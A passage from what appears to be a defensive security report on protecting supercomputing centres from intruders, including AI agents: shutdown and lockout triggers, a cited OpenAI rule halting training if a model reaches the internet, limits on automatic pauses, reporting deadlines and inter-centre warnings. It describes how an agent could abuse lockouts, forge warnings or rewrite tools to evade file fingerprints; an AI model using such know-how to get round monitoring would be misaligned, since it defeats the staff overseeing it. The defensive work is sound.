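An intruder could also trigger automatic lockouts or shutdowns to disrupt the centre. If repeated failed logins lock an account, an agent that knows the usernames can lock everyone out. If one suspicious job stops the whole machine, an intruder with a single account can cause an outage that would otherwise need administrator rights. Either attack could also distract staff from a theft elsewhere.

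The best triggers are events that have no legitimate cause and that an outsider can't easily stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes one at OpenAI, where work stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model in training has reached the internet. A classified centre could disconnect any node that tried to contact an outside address. If the signs were less certain, software could pause the account's jobs and block its outgoing data, both of which staff can reverse within minutes. The person on call would decide whether to order a full shutdown, and should be able to do so without a director's approval.

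Limiting automatic account pauses would reduce how much work an intruder could sabotage by triggering them. For example, after ten pauses in an hour, the software could stop pausing accounts and alert staff. An intruder might deliberately trigger the limit, so the centre should treat reaching it as a serious alarm. It might then block all outgoing data until someone has investigated, while letting calculations continue.

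If a supercomputing centre adopted OpenAI's rule that everything stops when the control system fails, a faulty server could halt a thousand harmless simulations. The centre could instead apply the rule to agents and to jobs that handle controlled data, and let other jobs continue.

### Telling other centres and the government

Most legal deadlines for reporting an incident are much longer than an agent needs to act. Defence contractors must report a cyber incident that affects controlled defence information within 72 hours of discovering it, and must keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days. An agent acting every five seconds could take 51,840 actions in 72 hours. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, CISA has also proposed a 72-hour deadline for operators of critical infrastructure, with 24 hours for reporting a ransom payment. Civilian federal agencies must notify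 CISA within an hour of their security staff identifying an incident.

The US export rules known as ITAR also require anyone who learns that controlled military data has gone to China, or to another country under a US arms embargo, to inform the State Department immediately. Staff may therefore need to know where the stolen data went before they fully understand how the intruder got in, which is another reason to keep records of outgoing traffic.

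These reports help investigators and may bring expert assistance. Zurier (2026) reports in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* that Countershift, the FBI's new programme for strengthening cyber defences, aims partly to streamline reporting so that cases reach people who can respond at once. But a report to the government does not automatically warn other centres. In 2020 the operators of Britain's regional machines largely kept what they knew to themselves. Davenport thinks universities outside that group were much worse off than Bath, and wants a national rethink of emergency communications.

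The warnings would also need different content. Bath received digital fingerprints of two files the intruder had left at another centre, and a caution that the intruder might have compiled the files separately on each machine, which would change the fingerprints. An AI agent could easily write new tools for every site, so centres would do better to share which accounts the intruder used, which addresses it connected to and what it tried to do.

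Centres could automate their most urgent warnings. When one centre suspends a user for a suspected intrusion, it could send a signed message to every other centre where that person has an account, and each could pause the account until its own staff had checked it. A false warning would inconvenience one researcher for a few hours. These messages should not be able to shut down a whole machine, because an intruder who forged a message could then close a dozen centres at once.

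Classified sites would need a route for warnings that is separate from their shared network, such as a secure telephone line, because an intruder on that network might be able to read or block warnings sent over it.
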